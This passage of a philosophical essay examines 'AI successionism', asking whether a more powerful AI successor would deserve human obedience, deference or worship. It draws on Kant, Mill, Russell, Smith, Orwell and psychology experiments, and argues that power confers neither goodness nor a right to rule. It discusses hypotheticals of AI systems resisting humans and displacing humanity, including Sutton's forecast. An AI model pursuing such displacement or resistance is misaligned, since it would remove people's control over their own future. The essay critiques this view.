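Geach's argument also relies less on power than the phrase "power-worship" suggests. He holds that people learn what is bad through reason, and that God's command then makes the prohibition absolute. He never says that an almighty being could make cruelty a virtue by ordering it, and he rules out applying his argument to any lesser power. A successor might be far stronger than any human government and still be a finite being that didn't create humanity and doesn't keep the world in existence. It would then be in the same position as Zeus, and by Geach's own standard it makes sense for Prometheus to defy Zeus.

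### Succession and resistance

Much like the Athenians, Sutton moves from a forecast to an instruction when he advises against resisting the machines, though he doesn't argue that might makes right. He gives this advice even though Truthdig quotes him as saying that they may "displace us from existence". He is making a prediction if he means that resistance would fail, and giving advice if he means that it would do more harm than good. The value of that advice depends on what the machines would do to people who gave in, which we don't know, whereas the Athenians told the Melians their terms. Neither the prediction nor the advice would give the machines a right that humans would violate by resisting.

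He is more conciliatory in IBM's Japanese-language interview *The man who taught AI to learn says human-level intelligence is closer than you think*, where he extends his comparison of AIs to offspring. Parents guide and teach their children, who eventually become independent, and children who see compassion, fairness and cooperation at home adopt those values. He thinks AIs could learn the same way. If humans raise them with trust, they will learn to live alongside humans. If humans treat them as adversaries, they may build systems with strong reasons to resist.

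This is a reasonable argument for treating AIs decently, but it supports only coexistence, which is much less than obedience. Part of it is a warning about what happens to people who make enemies of the strong, and that part is again advice about prudence. The rest depends on the machines learning to be fair, but a successor that had learned fairness would not think its strength entitled it to rule. Similarly, grown children don't gain a right to govern their parents when they become stronger or cleverer than them.

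The same is true between groups of people. If reliable tests showed that one nation was considerably cleverer than its neighbour, one might predict that it would grow richer, build better weapons and win any war between them. Hardly anyone would now conclude that the neighbour's citizens had a duty to obey it. Europeans once made that claim about the peoples they conquered. In 1550 the Spanish scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda argued at Valladolid that Spain could rightfully subdue the native peoples of the Americas by force, partly because they were naturally inferior in reason.

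A successionist may answer that the gap between humans and their successor would be far wider than any gap between nations, and more like the one between humans and cattle. But people don't think that cattle have a duty to obey them, or that a cow does wrong by breaking out of its field. When people defend what they do to cattle, they usually say that a cow's interests count for less than a person's, which is a claim about moral status, not strength.

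## Admiring power, respecting goodness and worship

Someone can agree that strength gives no right to rule and still think that humans would owe reverence to a far greater being. People who look up at a mountain range feel small but not obliged to obey it, and their sense of smallness seems to reflect something true about the mountains. A successor that solved old problems in mathematics in an afternoon and repaired the climate within a year might produce the same feeling in nearly everyone, including people who had nothing to fear from it. People could easily take that feeling as a sign that the successor deserved deference.

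Some of the talk about successors is already partly religious. In an episode of Vox's podcast The Gray Area, Sigal Samuel discusses how successionism borrows old ideas of salvation and transcendence, and why worshipping AI is dangerous. Immanuel Kant's distinction between admiration and respect in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) is a useful starting point for working out what, if anything, is worth worshipping.

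### The great man and the humble man

Kant observes that people can admire things as well as persons, including high mountains, the number and distance of the stars, and the strength and speed of animals. They can also admire a man for his humour, courage or rank, even to the point of astonishment, and still not respect him. Kant quotes the French writer Fontenelle: "I bow before a great man, but my mind does not bow." Kant adds that his own mind bows to a humble, plain man who is more upright than he is, whether he likes it or not, even if he holds his head high to remind the man of Kant's higher rank.

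Kant's explanation is that the upright man's example shows him a moral law and, because the man keeps it, proves that people can. When Kant compares his own conduct with that law, his conceit suffers. A great man's power has no such effect, since it isn't wrong to be weaker than someone else. Kant adds that respect is uncomfortable enough for people to look for faults in whoever inspires it, sometimes even the dead.

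The philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished appraisal respect, which is esteem for someone's character or conduct, from recognition respect, which means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person. Only appraisal respect depends on merit. Kant's mind bows out of appraisal respect, but he insists on recognition respect too. He holds that every rational creature is an end in itself and never merely a means, and that this limits even God's will towards his creatures. On that view, a rational successor and humans would owe each other recognition respect, whichever of them was cleverer, but the successor would have to earn esteem.

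Kant's distinction supports an argument that doesn't depend on the rest of his ethics. An attitude is *fitting* when its object really has the quality that the attitude responds to. Fear fits a charging bull and doesn't fit a sleeping kitten, however much someone dreads kittens. The argument then runs:

1. Admiration for power responds to what a being can do.
2. Respect for goodness responds to what a being aims at and how it treats others.
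3. A being can do a great deal while aiming at bad things and treating others badly.
4. So admiration for its power can be fitting when respect for its goodness is not.
5. So the fact that a being rightly inspires awe doesn't show that it is morally good.

The cruel surgeon is enough to establish the third premise, and the fourth follows from the first three. The last step requires more than showing that awe can occur without goodness, because smoke can occur without fire and is still evidence of fire. But if a tyrant and a benefactor can do exactly the same things, awe at their power fits both equally and can't help anyone tell them apart. It is evidence only that the being is powerful, which people already knew from watching it. If powerful beings were usually good, people would have a reason to expect goodness from a powerful successor, but their awe would add nothing to that reason.

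### Storms, generals and the sublime

Awe feels elevating, though, unlike a neutral judgement of someone's strength, and people may reasonably wonder why it does if its object has no special worth. Kant offers an answer in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790). He defines might as a power that is superior to great hindrances, and dominion as might that is also superior to the resistance of something that itself has might. Nature is "dynamically sublime" when people see it as a might that has no dominion over them. His examples include thunderclouds, volcanoes, hurricanes and the ocean in a storm.

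The viewer sees that physically resisting the storm would be useless, but he is somewhere safe, so he can consider this without panic. He then notices that he has a different kind of power to resist, because the storm could take his property, his health and his life but could not make it right for him to give up his principles. When those are at stake, Kant says, nature's might is no reason to "bow down before it". Strictly speaking, the sublime is in the viewer's mind and not in the storm.

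If Kant's account is right, people who treat awe as a sign of the storm's superior worth misunderstand their own feeling. Kant admits that the account looks far-fetched, but answers that people needn't be conscious of the principle behind their judgements. Many will still doubt that hikers awed by a waterfall are discovering their moral independence. Even if the account is only a possibility, it is useful because it shows that awe could be elevating without its object being good.

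A successor would differ from a storm in two ways that matter to Kant's account. Kant thinks nobody who is really afraid can judge what is sublime. A person can watch a hurricane safely from a stone house, but there might be no safe place from which to watch a successor. A successor might also be able to change what people believe, by persuasion or by interfering with their brains, which a storm can't do. If it could, Kant would be wrong to think that power can't reach the personality. People would then be less protected from a successor, but they wouldn't have more reason to revere it.

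Kant applies the same thinking to God. He rejects the view, held by most nations, that people should lie face down before the God they imagine in tempests and earthquakes. Admiring divine greatness takes calm and free judgement, he argues, and a man who is terrified because he has offended an irresistible and just will is incapable of it. Kant understands religion as living a good life. He calls dread of an all-powerful being superstition, and says it can produce only flattery and begging for favours.

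His remarks about soldiers are less attractive, but they support the argument, perhaps unintentionally. He says that people may debate whether a statesman or a general deserves more respect, but that we favour the general when we judge aesthetically. He thinks war itself has something sublime about it if the armies keep order and respect the rights of civilians, while a long peace encourages commerce, cowardice and "effeminacy". If we really find the general more sublime than the statesman who kept the peace, our sense of the sublime is a poor guide to which of them did more good.

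### Whether power could set the standard

A more radical objection challenges the argument's assumption that the most powerful being could aim at bad things. Perhaps whatever that being wants is good by definition. The third premise would then be false of the most powerful being, and recognising its supreme power would mean recognising that its will was good.

Plato examined this idea in the *Euthyphro*. Socrates meets Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father over the death of a labourer. Euthyphro's family are appalled, but he is sure that he is acting piously and points out that Zeus put his own father in chains. When Socrates asks what piety is, Euthyphro eventually answers that it is what all the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

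Suppose the gods love pious acts because those acts are pious. Then the gods are responding to something about the acts that would be there whether or not the gods loved them. A god who loved something else would be making a mistake, so even a god can fail to meet the standard of goodness.

If things are pious because the gods love them, then the gods can't love mercy for being pious, since it isn't pious until they love it. If they had loved cruelty, cruelty would have been pious. Leibniz also objected that this kind of view makes it pointless to praise God, who would be equally praiseworthy for doing the opposite.

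Inferring a successor's goodness from its power requires the second answer, but that answer makes the conclusion nearly empty. A successor that poisoned children would be "good" in the same sense as one that cured them, provided that each was the strongest being around. Someone could accept this, but admirers who call a successor good mean to say something about it that might have been false. For that, it must be possible to be powerful without being good.

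### Mill's refusal

In lectures published in 1858, the Oxford theologian Henry Longueville Mansel argued that human beings can't know what goodness is like in an infinite being. This was a subtler position than claiming that God's will makes things good. Mansel thought that a God modelled on the highest human morality couldn't account for the suffering of innocent people and the prosperity of wicked ones. He concluded that God's goodness must differ from human goodness in more than scale, and that nobody was competent to reject a religious doctrine merely because it seemed morally bad.

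Mansel had taken his view of the limits of knowledge from the Scottish philosopher Sir William Hamilton, whom John Stuart Mill attacked in a book in 1865. In *Mill on Hamilton's Philosophy*, Mill called Mansel's conclusion "the most morally pernicious doctrine now current". He argued that infinite goodness should still be goodness, just as infinite space is still space, and should differ from human goodness only in degree. If God has some other quality instead, calling it "goodness" applies a word of praise to something unknown, and nobody can sincerely praise a quality without any idea of what it is.

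Mill imagines hearing that the world is ruled by a being whose principles are unknown, except that the highest human morality does not approve of them. If convinced of this, he would bear his fate as best he could, but he would refuse to call the being good. Whatever power it has over him, "he shall not compel me to worship him", and if it can send him to hell for refusing, "to hell I will go". Mill fully concedes the being's power and withholds only the judgement that it is good, which its power does not support.

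He also noticed that clergymen who reasoned like Mansel made only God's goodness incomprehensible. By God's power they meant what everyone means by power, including the ability to throw people into hell. Mill suspected they did this because an idea can frighten people into obedience only if it connects with feelings they really have, while a mysterious goodness is convenient for anyone teaching doctrines that conflict with ordinary goodness. People who admire a future successor could fall into the same habit. If they describe its abilities in exact figures but call its values too advanced for humans to grasp, they give their listeners no reason to think well of it.

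Mansel objected that a son may recognise the goodness of his father's actions without wholly understanding them. Mill never denied this. In his introduction to Mill's book, Alan Ryan thinks Mansel mostly had this weaker claim in mind, that God has a plan that is good in the ordinary sense but people can't know how it works. Ryan still judges that Mill won the dispute.

The weaker claim is sensible, within limits. A small girl whose father holds her down for an injection may trust him even though she can't see the point of it, because he has fed and comforted her all her life. But her trust is based on kindness of a sort she already understands. If everything he did looked cruel to her, she would soon stop believing that he had good reasons. Similarly, a successor's baffling acts wouldn't prove that it was wicked, but they wouldn't give people a reason to trust it either. Any trust would have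 to come from other acts that people could recognise as good.

### Russell on force and resignation

The problem Mansel was trying to solve disappears if no good being rules the world, but the temptation to revere power remains. Russell (1903) introduces this temptation in *A Free Man's Worship* with a fable. God has grown tired of the angels' praise because he deserves it, having given them endless joy. He decides that undeserved praise from beings he tortured would be more amusing. He makes the world and waits while humans evolve, invent sin, and thank him for the strength to give up what pleasures they have. When their worship is perfect, he sends another sun crashing into theirs. He says that it was a good play and that he will have it performed again.

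The fable works because readers see at once that its God deserves no praise, though he could hardly be more powerful. Bertrand Russell then says that science presents a world even more purposeless than the fable's, and that people in it must choose between worshipping force and worshipping goodness. He names the worship of force after Moloch, the god to whom people in the Bible sacrifice their children, and describes it as the submission of a slave who doesn't dare to think, even privately, that his master deserves no praise. Russell finds the same attitude in Carlyle, in Nietzsche, and in people who base morality on the struggle for survival and assume that whoever survives must be the fittest. Larry Page's "let the best minds win" comes close to this last view.

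Russell doesn't recommend permanent rebellion, because he thinks indignation keeps a person's thoughts tied to the thing they hate. Everyone suffers losses through illness, poverty and death, and he considers it part of wisdom to accept them without bitterness. His view therefore allows people to submit to power without worshipping it, as a person can accept dying of cancer without thinking well of the cancer. People living under a successor they couldn't remove might do well to accept it in the same way, which wouldn't commit them to any opinion of its merits.

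In the essay, Russell moves from saying that power isn't goodness to saying that power is bad. This doesn't follow, since the same strength can build a dam or break it, and he needs only the claim that power is neutral. He also takes comfort in thinking that humans are superior to the forces that kill them, because humans know good and evil and can judge nature, while nature can't judge them. A successor could judge humans in return, perhaps more accurately than they judge themselves, so this comfort wouldn't apply. The distinction between force and goodness would still apply, because a being may judge well and act badly. It also doesn't depend on the essay's philosophical background, which Russell described in 1929 as more Platonic than what he then believed.

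### The Star Maker and the drowned extras

In his novel *Star Maker* (1937), the English philosopher Olaf Stapledon imagined a creator who is much harder to dismiss than Russell's cruel and petty God. The narrator is sitting on a hill at night when he leaves his body and travels through the universe. His mind joins with those of other beings until they form a single cosmic mind, which glimpses the creator at the climax. The Star Maker is an artist who learns as he makes one cosmos after another, and ours is neither the first nor the last. He studies his creatures' lives with perfect clarity but doesn't help them. If he feels any pity, a "frosty ecstasy" of contemplation overcomes it. The narrator feels anguish and horror at this, but he also finds himself praising the Star Maker.

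In a 1943 letter to Arthur C. Clarke, the Christian writer C. S. Lewis said that Stapledon's novel ended in "sheer devil worship". He objected that its narrator gives a great and pitiless artist the praise due only to a good God. Lewis separated talent from goodness in his view of Stapledon too, writing elsewhere that he admired Stapledon's invention but not his philosophy.

Lewis's charge is partly unfair. The narrator never pretends that the Star Maker is kind, and he expresses his horror throughout. If he is praising the scale and beauty of what the Star Maker can do, his praise is an extreme form of what Kant calls admiration, and it may be fitting. But he also comes to accept, on behalf of creatures who are in pain, that contemplation ranks above love in the Star Maker.

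Suppose a film director got a magnificent flood scene by letting some of his extras drown. The scene might be no less magnificent for it, and an honest critic could say so. But it would be grotesque to tell the extras that the film's quality gave them a reason to drown without protest. The inhabitants of the Star Maker's universe are in the same position as the extras, so his skill may merit their astonishment, but it doesn't entitle him to their consent.

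Stapledon may have partly agreed. His narrator returns to the hill, with Europe close to war, and says he has two lights to guide him, the small circle of human community and the cold light of the stars. He doesn't conclude that the starlight should replace human community, and he returns to the human struggle more determined than before.

### Grounds for worship

Worship asks for more than admiration or esteem. It combines reverence with submission, and if anything deserves it, only a being of supreme worth does. James Rachels argued in "God and Human Attitudes" (1971) that nothing could deserve it. His argument has three steps:

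1. If any being is God, that being must be a fitting object of worship.
2. No being could be a fitting object of worship, because worship requires people to abandon their role as autonomous moral agents.
3. So no being could be God.

Rachels uses "autonomy" to mean acting on one's own judgement of what is right. He takes worship to include recognising that God has an unqualified claim to obedience, and he thinks no moral agent can make that commitment. One could reply that God would only command what was right, but Rachels answers that people can't know a being is God without first judging that it is good and that its commands are right. Kant had made a similar point about Abraham in a late work on the university faculties. He thought that when Abraham heard a voice telling him to kill his son, he should have answered that he was certain he ought not to do it and not certain that the voice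 was God's.

Rachels's second premise depends on a demanding idea of worship that many believers would reject. In the Book of Genesis, Abraham worships God but still uses his own judgement when he bargains over the destruction of Sodom and asks whether the judge of all the earth should not do right. A believer might also decide, after long reflection, that God is perfectly good, and obey for that reason. She would seem to be exercising her autonomy rather than surrendering it, as long as she remained willing to reconsider. So the argument probably doesn't show that God is impossible. It does support the narrower point that people would have to judge that a being deserved their submission before they could properly submit to it, however powerful it was.

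Many theists say that people have a duty to worship God. In "The Grounds of Worship" (2006), Tim Bayne and Yujin Nagasawa ask what fact about God could create such a duty, and they find difficulties with each proposal they consider. They add that these difficulties might count against God's existence, because theists generally hold that it is a necessary truth that people have this duty.

Two common proposals are that people should worship God because he created them or because he is supremely great. Both are weak reasons to worship a successor to humanity. Children may owe their parents gratitude for bringing them into the world, but they don't owe them worship. Humans would have created an artificial successor, so it would owe any such gratitude to them. A successor that ended disease would deserve enormous gratitude, but so do the people who developed vaccines, and nobody worships them.

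The claim that a being's greatness creates a duty to worship it faces a dilemma. If the duty grows with greatness, people would already owe a little worship to the cleverest human alive, which is absurd. If the duty arises only when greatness reaches its maximum, as theists usually say, a successor far greater than humans would deserve no worship, because it would still be finite.

If only a supremely worthy being is owed worship, worshipping a wicked one seems worse than a mistake. David Lewis argued for this in "Divine Evil" (2007), which Philip Kitcher completed after Lewis's death. Lewis discusses the evil God would commit himself if, as some Christians believe, he condemned unbelievers to eternal torment, whereas philosophers usually discuss the evil God fails to prevent. He argues that no finite offence could deserve infinite punishment, and that a God who imposed it would be worse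 than any human tyrant. Lewis then considers Fritz, who admires Hitler but harms nobody. Most people would think worse of Fritz for his admiration. Lewis suggests that believers who worship a God they think inflicts eternal torment are uncomfortably like Fritz.

This doesn't apply to believers who reject eternal torment, and some who accept hell would say that its inhabitants choose it. The example also depends on Fritz admiring Hitler as a whole. A military historian who admires how a general moved his army but detests the army's purpose is doing something very different. Similarly, someone who revered a successor despite knowing that it had wiped out a people would deserve blame, but someone could admire its engineering without deserving blame.

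### The theist reply

Theists have a serious answer to much of this. They say that God's power can't be separated from his goodness, and that Mill, Russell and Lewis all imagine the power without the goodness and then object to the result. According to the doctrine of divine simplicity, which Thomas Aquinas defended, God's power and his goodness are the same reality, and only human minds describe them separately. Many theists also reject both answers to the Euthyphro question. They hold that God's own nature is the standard of goodness, so the standard is neither above God nor a product of his will.

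Robert Adams gave this idea its most careful modern form in *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999). He thinks that people use the word "good" successfully without knowing what goodness is, just as they used "water" for thousands of years before anyone knew that water is H₂O. He proposes that goodness is God, and that other things are excellent to the extent that they resemble God in the right way. He explains obligation separately, as coming from God's commands, which bind only if God is loving. In a 1973 paper, he argued that if God commanded cruelty for its own sake, it would not be wrong to disobey.

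Critics object that if God is the standard of goodness, calling God good is as uninformative as calling the standard metre a metre long. Adams can reply that what people already recognise as good restricts what the standard could turn out to be. Chemists might have discovered surprising things about water, but they could not have discovered that it was coal. Similarly, a thoroughly cruel being could not turn out to be the standard of goodness. This seems a good reply, and it preserves a role for ordinary moral judgement, as Mill wanted.

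Even if the theist reply succeeds completely, it justifies worship only of a being whose nature guarantees its goodness. No successor would have that guarantee, because its aims would depend on how engineers had built it or how it had evolved. Theists call it idolatry to give a creature the worship that belongs to God, and they have usually thought that impressive creatures make the most dangerous idols. So although Adams and Mill disagree about God, they have no reason to disagree about worshipping a successor.

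### Excellence of mind

A fair objection is that the argument so far treats intelligence as just another kind of power, like that of a volcano or an army, when understanding and imagination seem valuable in themselves. David Hume went further in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argued that the line between moral virtues and natural abilities such as wit and good sense is largely a matter of words, because both are qualities of mind that people approve of. If he was right, a being with a far better mind would be better in a legitimate sense, and awe at its mind would be a response to real value.

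Much of this is true. A proof can be worth understanding even if nobody ever uses it, and the death of a great mathematician is a loss beyond the loss to her friends. Some intellectual strengths are also partly moral. It takes honesty to follow evidence that shows one is wrong, and some generosity to understand an opponent properly. If a successor had these qualities, people who admired its mind would already be respecting part of its character.

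Kant also saw the difficulty, and conceded that great talents may inspire respect or something very like it. He explains that nobody can be sure how much of an ability is a natural gift and how much is hard work. Reason leads us to credit hard work, so the ability looks like merit, and it either shames other people or spurs them to follow the example in their own way. In Kant's example, common admirers lose all respect for Voltaire when they hear that he had a bad character, but a true scholar still respects his talents, because the scholar does the same kind of work and still takes Voltaire's as a standard.

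This explanation fits a successor badly. The makers of an artificial mind might know roughly how much of its ability they had given it, and it would have little merit for what it was given. It would have more if it had built up its abilities by persistence, but even then people would feel reproached by its example only if they could follow it. A young writer who reads Voltaire may feel that she should work harder. Abilities that no human could ever approach might not affect people that way, just as the distance of the stars doesn't.

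Kant's account may be too strict, since people seem to value Mozart's gift and not only his hours of practice. Even if so, the successionist's conclusion does not follow. An excellent mind gives others reasons to study it, protect it and mourn its loss, but these are not reasons to obey it or give up their place to it. Its excellence also does not show how it will treat those in its power.

Moral goodness would be a better ground for esteem, but even that would not give a successor the right to rule. Kant's mind bows to the humble man, but Kant does not therefore obey him. He says that respect for such a person is properly respect for the moral law that the person's example makes visible, and that law applied to Kant before the two of them met. A successor of outstanding goodness might likewise make people ashamed of how they had lived and show them that they could live better, but they would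 still have to do it themselves.

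## How admiration for power affects moral judgement

Awe need not distort moral judgement. An astronomer can marvel at an exploding star without thinking it good, and Fontenelle could bow to a great man without deferring to him inwardly. But Adam Smith and George Orwell both thought that most people are worse at this than Fontenelle. Smith argued that admiration makes people lenient towards the powerful, and Orwell argued that it makes them expect whoever is winning to keep winning. If they were right, a successor could gain moral credit simply by being impressive. Psychologists have since tested parts of the idea on students, toddlers and apes.

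### Adam Smith on the rich and the great

Adam Smith argues in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that people submit to the powerful because, unless envy interferes, they share another person's joy more fully than his grief. They do this because sharing joy is pleasant and sharing grief hurts. When they picture a king's life, they imagine near-perfect happiness and want it to last. So they favour his wishes and serve him for his own sake, though few will ever get anything from him in return.

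Smith's evidence comes from English history. He says that the execution of Charles I provoked more indignation than all the innocent deaths in the civil wars, and that compassion for James II, after a crowd seized him as he tried to escape by ship, almost prevented the revolution against him. Smith agrees that kings are the people's servants and that the people may resist or depose them. But he thinks this doctrine comes from reason and philosophy, and that natural feeling opposes it.

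In the chapter *Of the Corruption of Our Moral Sentiments*, Smith argues that respect for wealth and greatness harms moral judgement when people confuse it with respect for wisdom and virtue. He thinks it takes no special skill to tell the two feelings apart, but they are similar enough that "inattentive observers are very apt to mistake the one for the other". As a result, people resent a single lapse by a poor man more than a rich man's open and constant debauchery, and they even copy the rich man's vices because those are in fashion. Some ambitious men therefore turn to fraud, murder or civil war, expecting the splendour of their final position to hide how they reached it.

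Smith gives vivid examples but no measurements, and some of his claims are doubtful. He says that the crowd never envies its superiors, which is hard to reconcile with the pleasure many people take in a rich man's disgrace. Still, the mechanism he describes fits some of the case for a successor rather well. Daniel Faggella describes machines enjoying bliss beyond human imagining, which encourages people to sympathise with a happiness much greater than a king's and to feel that it would be a shame to spoil it. Someone moved by that description might forget to ask how the machines would treat everyone else.

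Smith also explains why the leniency is dangerous. He says people of middling rank mostly behave decently because they can't rise above the law and they need their neighbours' good opinion. Neither constraint works well on princes. A successor that no law could restrain and that needed nobody's approval would be like Smith's princes, so people would judge it most leniently when they had the fewest other defences against it.

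### Orwell on Burnham's predictions

The American political writer James Burnham argued in *The Managerial Revolution*, written in 1940, that a new class of executives, technicians, bureaucrats and soldiers was replacing the capitalists and would rule everywhere. Orwell, in *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (1946), found this plausible as a description of recent history. He was more interested in Burnham's specific forecasts, which kept going wrong, and he compared each one with the news when Burnham made it.

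| When Burnham wrote | What was happening | What he predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Germany had overrun much of Europe | Germany would win the war |
| End of 1941 | German troops were in the suburbs of Moscow | The Soviet Union would split apart |
| Early 1944 | The Soviet Union and Japan had just signed a new treaty | The Soviet Union would side with Japan to save it from total defeat |
| Winter 1944–45 | Soviet armies were advancing fast while the Western Allies were held up | The Soviet Union would conquer all of Eurasia |

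Within five years, Burnham predicted both German domination of Russia and Russian domination of Germany, each time expecting more of what was already happening. Orwell blamed this partly on cowardice and partly on the worship of power. He argued that someone in awe of power comes to believe that present trends will continue, so that "whoever is winning at the moment will always seem to be invincible", and expects change to be faster and more complete than it ever is.

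Orwell thought that the same attitude had damaged Burnham's moral judgement. Burnham wrote that the members of a rising order look monstrous to the old one, and that if they win, they "take care in due time of manners and morals". Orwell objected that on this view anything could become right if the dominant class willed it. In an essay on Stalin, Burnham remarked that people ordinarily think of deliberately starving several million people as something only gods do. Orwell allowed that this might be partly ironic, but he also heard fascinated admiration in it. If he was right, the size of the crime had become part of what made Stalin seem great to Burnham.

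The forecasts are weaker evidence than Orwell's tone suggests. Extending a trend is often the best a forecaster can do, and people with no awe of power do it too. Orwell calls capitalism "now obviously doomed" in the same essay. Burnham's change of sides is stronger evidence, but he may have just given too much weight to the latest news. To show that admiration was responsible, one would have to find that he was readier to predict continued success for regimes he admired than for regimes he disliked. Orwell expected a count to show that the left-wing press made fewer hostile references to Nazism while Germany was winning, but he hadn't done the count. He also concedes that Burnham's mistakes don't disprove the theory of managerial rule and only suggest why Burnham found it attractive.

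Forecasts about a successor need the same care. Someone who finds advanced machines thrilling may exaggerate how soon and how completely they will take over, which is a reason to check his forecast against those of people who don't share his excitement. His forecast may still be right, but it would be a mistake to infer from it, as Burnham did in 1940, that the winners' victory will settle what is right.

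### Moral credit for skill

Experiments can partly test Smith's claim that people confuse two kinds of respect. In *Witnessing excellence in action*, the psychologists Algoe and Haidt (2009) distinguished admiration, which they define as the response to extraordinary skill or talent, from elevation, the response to extraordinary virtue.

In their first study, 165 students at the University of Virginia each recalled an event of an assigned type, such as seeing someone do a good deed for another person, seeing someone overcome adversity, or getting something they had long hoped for. After exclusions, 135 remained. Those who recalled a good deed were the most likely to want to do the same, and also wanted to help other people. Those who recalled a triumph over adversity wanted to improve themselves and to tell others how impressive the person was. The two responses differ, as Smith thought.

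People's feelings about good deeds and about triumphs over adversity also overlap. When the students chose one word for their feeling, 20% of those who recalled a good deed and 16% of those who recalled a triumph over adversity chose "awe", "admiration" or a synonym. The groups had only 35 and 25 people, so this difference means little. Among students who said that another person had caused their feelings, 48% of the good-deed group had gained respect for that person, compared with 33% of the adversity group and 5% of those who recalled their own good fortune. Overcoming adversity often takes courage, however, so some of the adversity group's respect may have been for character.

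A second study, by Algoe and Haidt, used a cleaner example of skill. They randomly assigned 130 people to watch one of three short videos. One showed Trevor, who had founded a homeless shelter in Philadelphia as a boy, another showed the basketball star Michael Jordan dunking, and the third showed stand-up comedians. Viewers rated, from 0 to 6, how far the person had exceeded a normal person's talent and how far he had exceeded a normal person's "kindness, generosity, or some other type of moral virtue". Trevor scored 5.21 for virtue and Jordan 5.74 for talent. But Jordan also scored 3.15 for virtue, while the comedians scored 0.36.

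The viewers may have given Jordan moral credit for his athletic ability, which would be an example of the confusion Smith described, but the result has other explanations. Algoe and Haidt asked the question only to check that each video had its intended effect. The viewers probably already knew a good deal about Jordan. "Some other type of moral virtue" could include the discipline needed to play so well, and the comedians may have been an unusually low baseline for kindness. Clips of an unknown player making the same shots would be a better test.

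People may also praise the morals of skilled people to gain something from them, and not by mistake. *Elevation, an emotion for prosocial contagion* (2019) points out that praising an expert, even for moral qualities, raises the expert's standing to the praiser's own disadvantage, but that helping experts can be worthwhile if it brings a chance to learn from them. On this explanation, an apprentice may call his master a good man in order to be taught. People hoping for favours from a successor would have a similar motive to call it good, and others who heard them might believe it.

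People don't keep the two attitudes apart in everyday usage either. In *The Everyday Moral Judge* (2016), which collected people's memories of moral emotions, respect and admiration each arose from achievements as well as from helping. Four of the 44 memories of respect mentioned the other person's higher position in a hierarchy, which is far from worshipping the powerful. But when someone reports "respect" for a successor, a listener can't tell from the word what the successor has done to earn it.

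### Prestige and dominance

People may defer to an expert because they admire him or to a bully because they fear him. The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed in 2001 that humans have two kinds of rank: *dominance*, which someone gains by threatening force, and *prestige*, which people freely give to someone whose skill they value. In Algoe and Haidt's summary of the theory, prestige arose because humans learn mostly by copying. Someone who excels at hunting or boat-building attracts followers who want to stay close and learn, whereas a dominant person's inferiors want to keep away from him.

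Joey Cheng and colleagues compared dominance and prestige as routes to influence in "Two Ways to the Top" (2013). Groups of strangers worked together on a task and then rated one another. The researchers measured each person's influence from those ratings, the judgements of outside observers, and how far the person had actually swayed the group. Dominant and prestigious people both had more influence than others, but group members liked only the prestigious ones. In a second study, which used eye tracking, people watching clips of the groups looked longer at both types than at others.

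This complicates the picture in Smith and Orwell. The groups let intimidating people lead without coming to like them, so influence is poor evidence of approval. A successor might likewise have enormous influence over people who thought badly of it. But the group members had only recently met and could soon leave. The case of Burnham, who had years to get used to the dictators, suggests that dislike may not last, although he is only one man.

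Very young children seem to distinguish winning from bullying. Thomas, Thomsen and colleagues (2018), in *Toddlers prefer those who win but not when they win by force*, ran seven experiments with puppets. In the first, two puppets tried to cross a stage in opposite directions and blocked each other until one gave way. Of 23 toddlers aged 21 to 31 months, 20 then chose the winner. When the winner instead knocked its rival aside, 18 of 22 toddlers reached for the rival.

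Children don't appear to be born with a preference for winners. In UC Irvine's *Babies prefer those who defer in conflicts, toddlers pick winners* (2019), the same researchers found that babies preferred the puppet that gave way, and had no preference when both puppets reached their goals without a conflict. The preference seems to shift to winners between 16 and 21 months. In a later set of experiments, *Toddlers’ sensitivity to dominance traits from faces* (2023), which used faces instead of puppets, toddlers looked longer at the less dominant faces, perhaps because these seemed less threatening. Looking at a face is not the same as liking the person, but the result fits the idea that toddlers are drawn to success and wary of aggression.

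In "Bonobos Prefer Individuals That Hinder Others over Those That Help" (2018), Christopher Krupenye and Brian Hare showed bonobos a character trying to reach a goal, a second that helped it and a third that obstructed it. In three experiments the bonobos favoured the one that obstructed, and in a fourth they chose a dominant character over a subordinate one. Krupenye and Hare suggest that bonobos see hindering as a sign of dominance and are attracted to dominant individuals. Ashley Thomas, who led the toddler research, told MEL Magazine that the toddlers responded differently because they cared how the winner had won.

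That contrast between species is now less certain. Part of the evidence about humans comes from a 2007 experiment by Kiley Hamlin and colleagues, in which babies preferred a shape that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates* reports that a new attempt to repeat the experiment has called the result into question. In *Stability of infants’ preference for prosocial others* (2017), only 13 of 20 infants chose the helper, which could easily happen by chance. These failures don't refute the toddler experiments, which used older children and a different kind of conflict. But the toddler experiments are also small, and a child's single choice of puppet could have many causes.

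None of these experiments involved a being greater than humans. The puppets were equals until one of them won, and Jordan was a man whom the viewers could hope to resemble a little. That hope may matter, because Algoe and Haidt cite earlier research in which students who read about a brilliant fellow student became more enthusiastic about their own goals only if they thought they could become as brilliant. People couldn't hope to match a successor's abilities, so they might not feel ordinary admiration for it at all. The experiments also measured which puppet a child reached for or what word a student wrote down, and nobody had to decide whether to obey or to give up a place in the world.

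The toddler results suggest one way people could misjudge a successor. The children turned against force when they could see it, but in the first experiment they saw only that one puppet gave way, and they could not tell whether it did so from politeness or fear. Thomas says that low-status animals sometimes avoid high-status ones to escape the threat of aggression. A successor so strong that nobody dared oppose it would rarely need to use force, so an onlooker might struggle to tell whether people stepped aside for it out of fear or because they thought well of it.

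### Kulveit on why successionism spreads

Feelings other than admiration could also make people welcome a successor. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit offers a different explanation, treating ideas as things that mutate and compete for human minds. He asks why successionism would spread whether or not it is true, and sets aside the question of its truth.

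Kulveit's explanation starts from the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. His central case is someone who works to make AI more powerful, has heard the argument that such AI could end human control of the future, and wants to be a good person. Sadness at the thought that machines will outdo everything humans are proud of adds to this discomfort, as does fear of extinction. People also dislike being on the losing side of history, and they have learned from the last few centuries to expect new technology to make life better.

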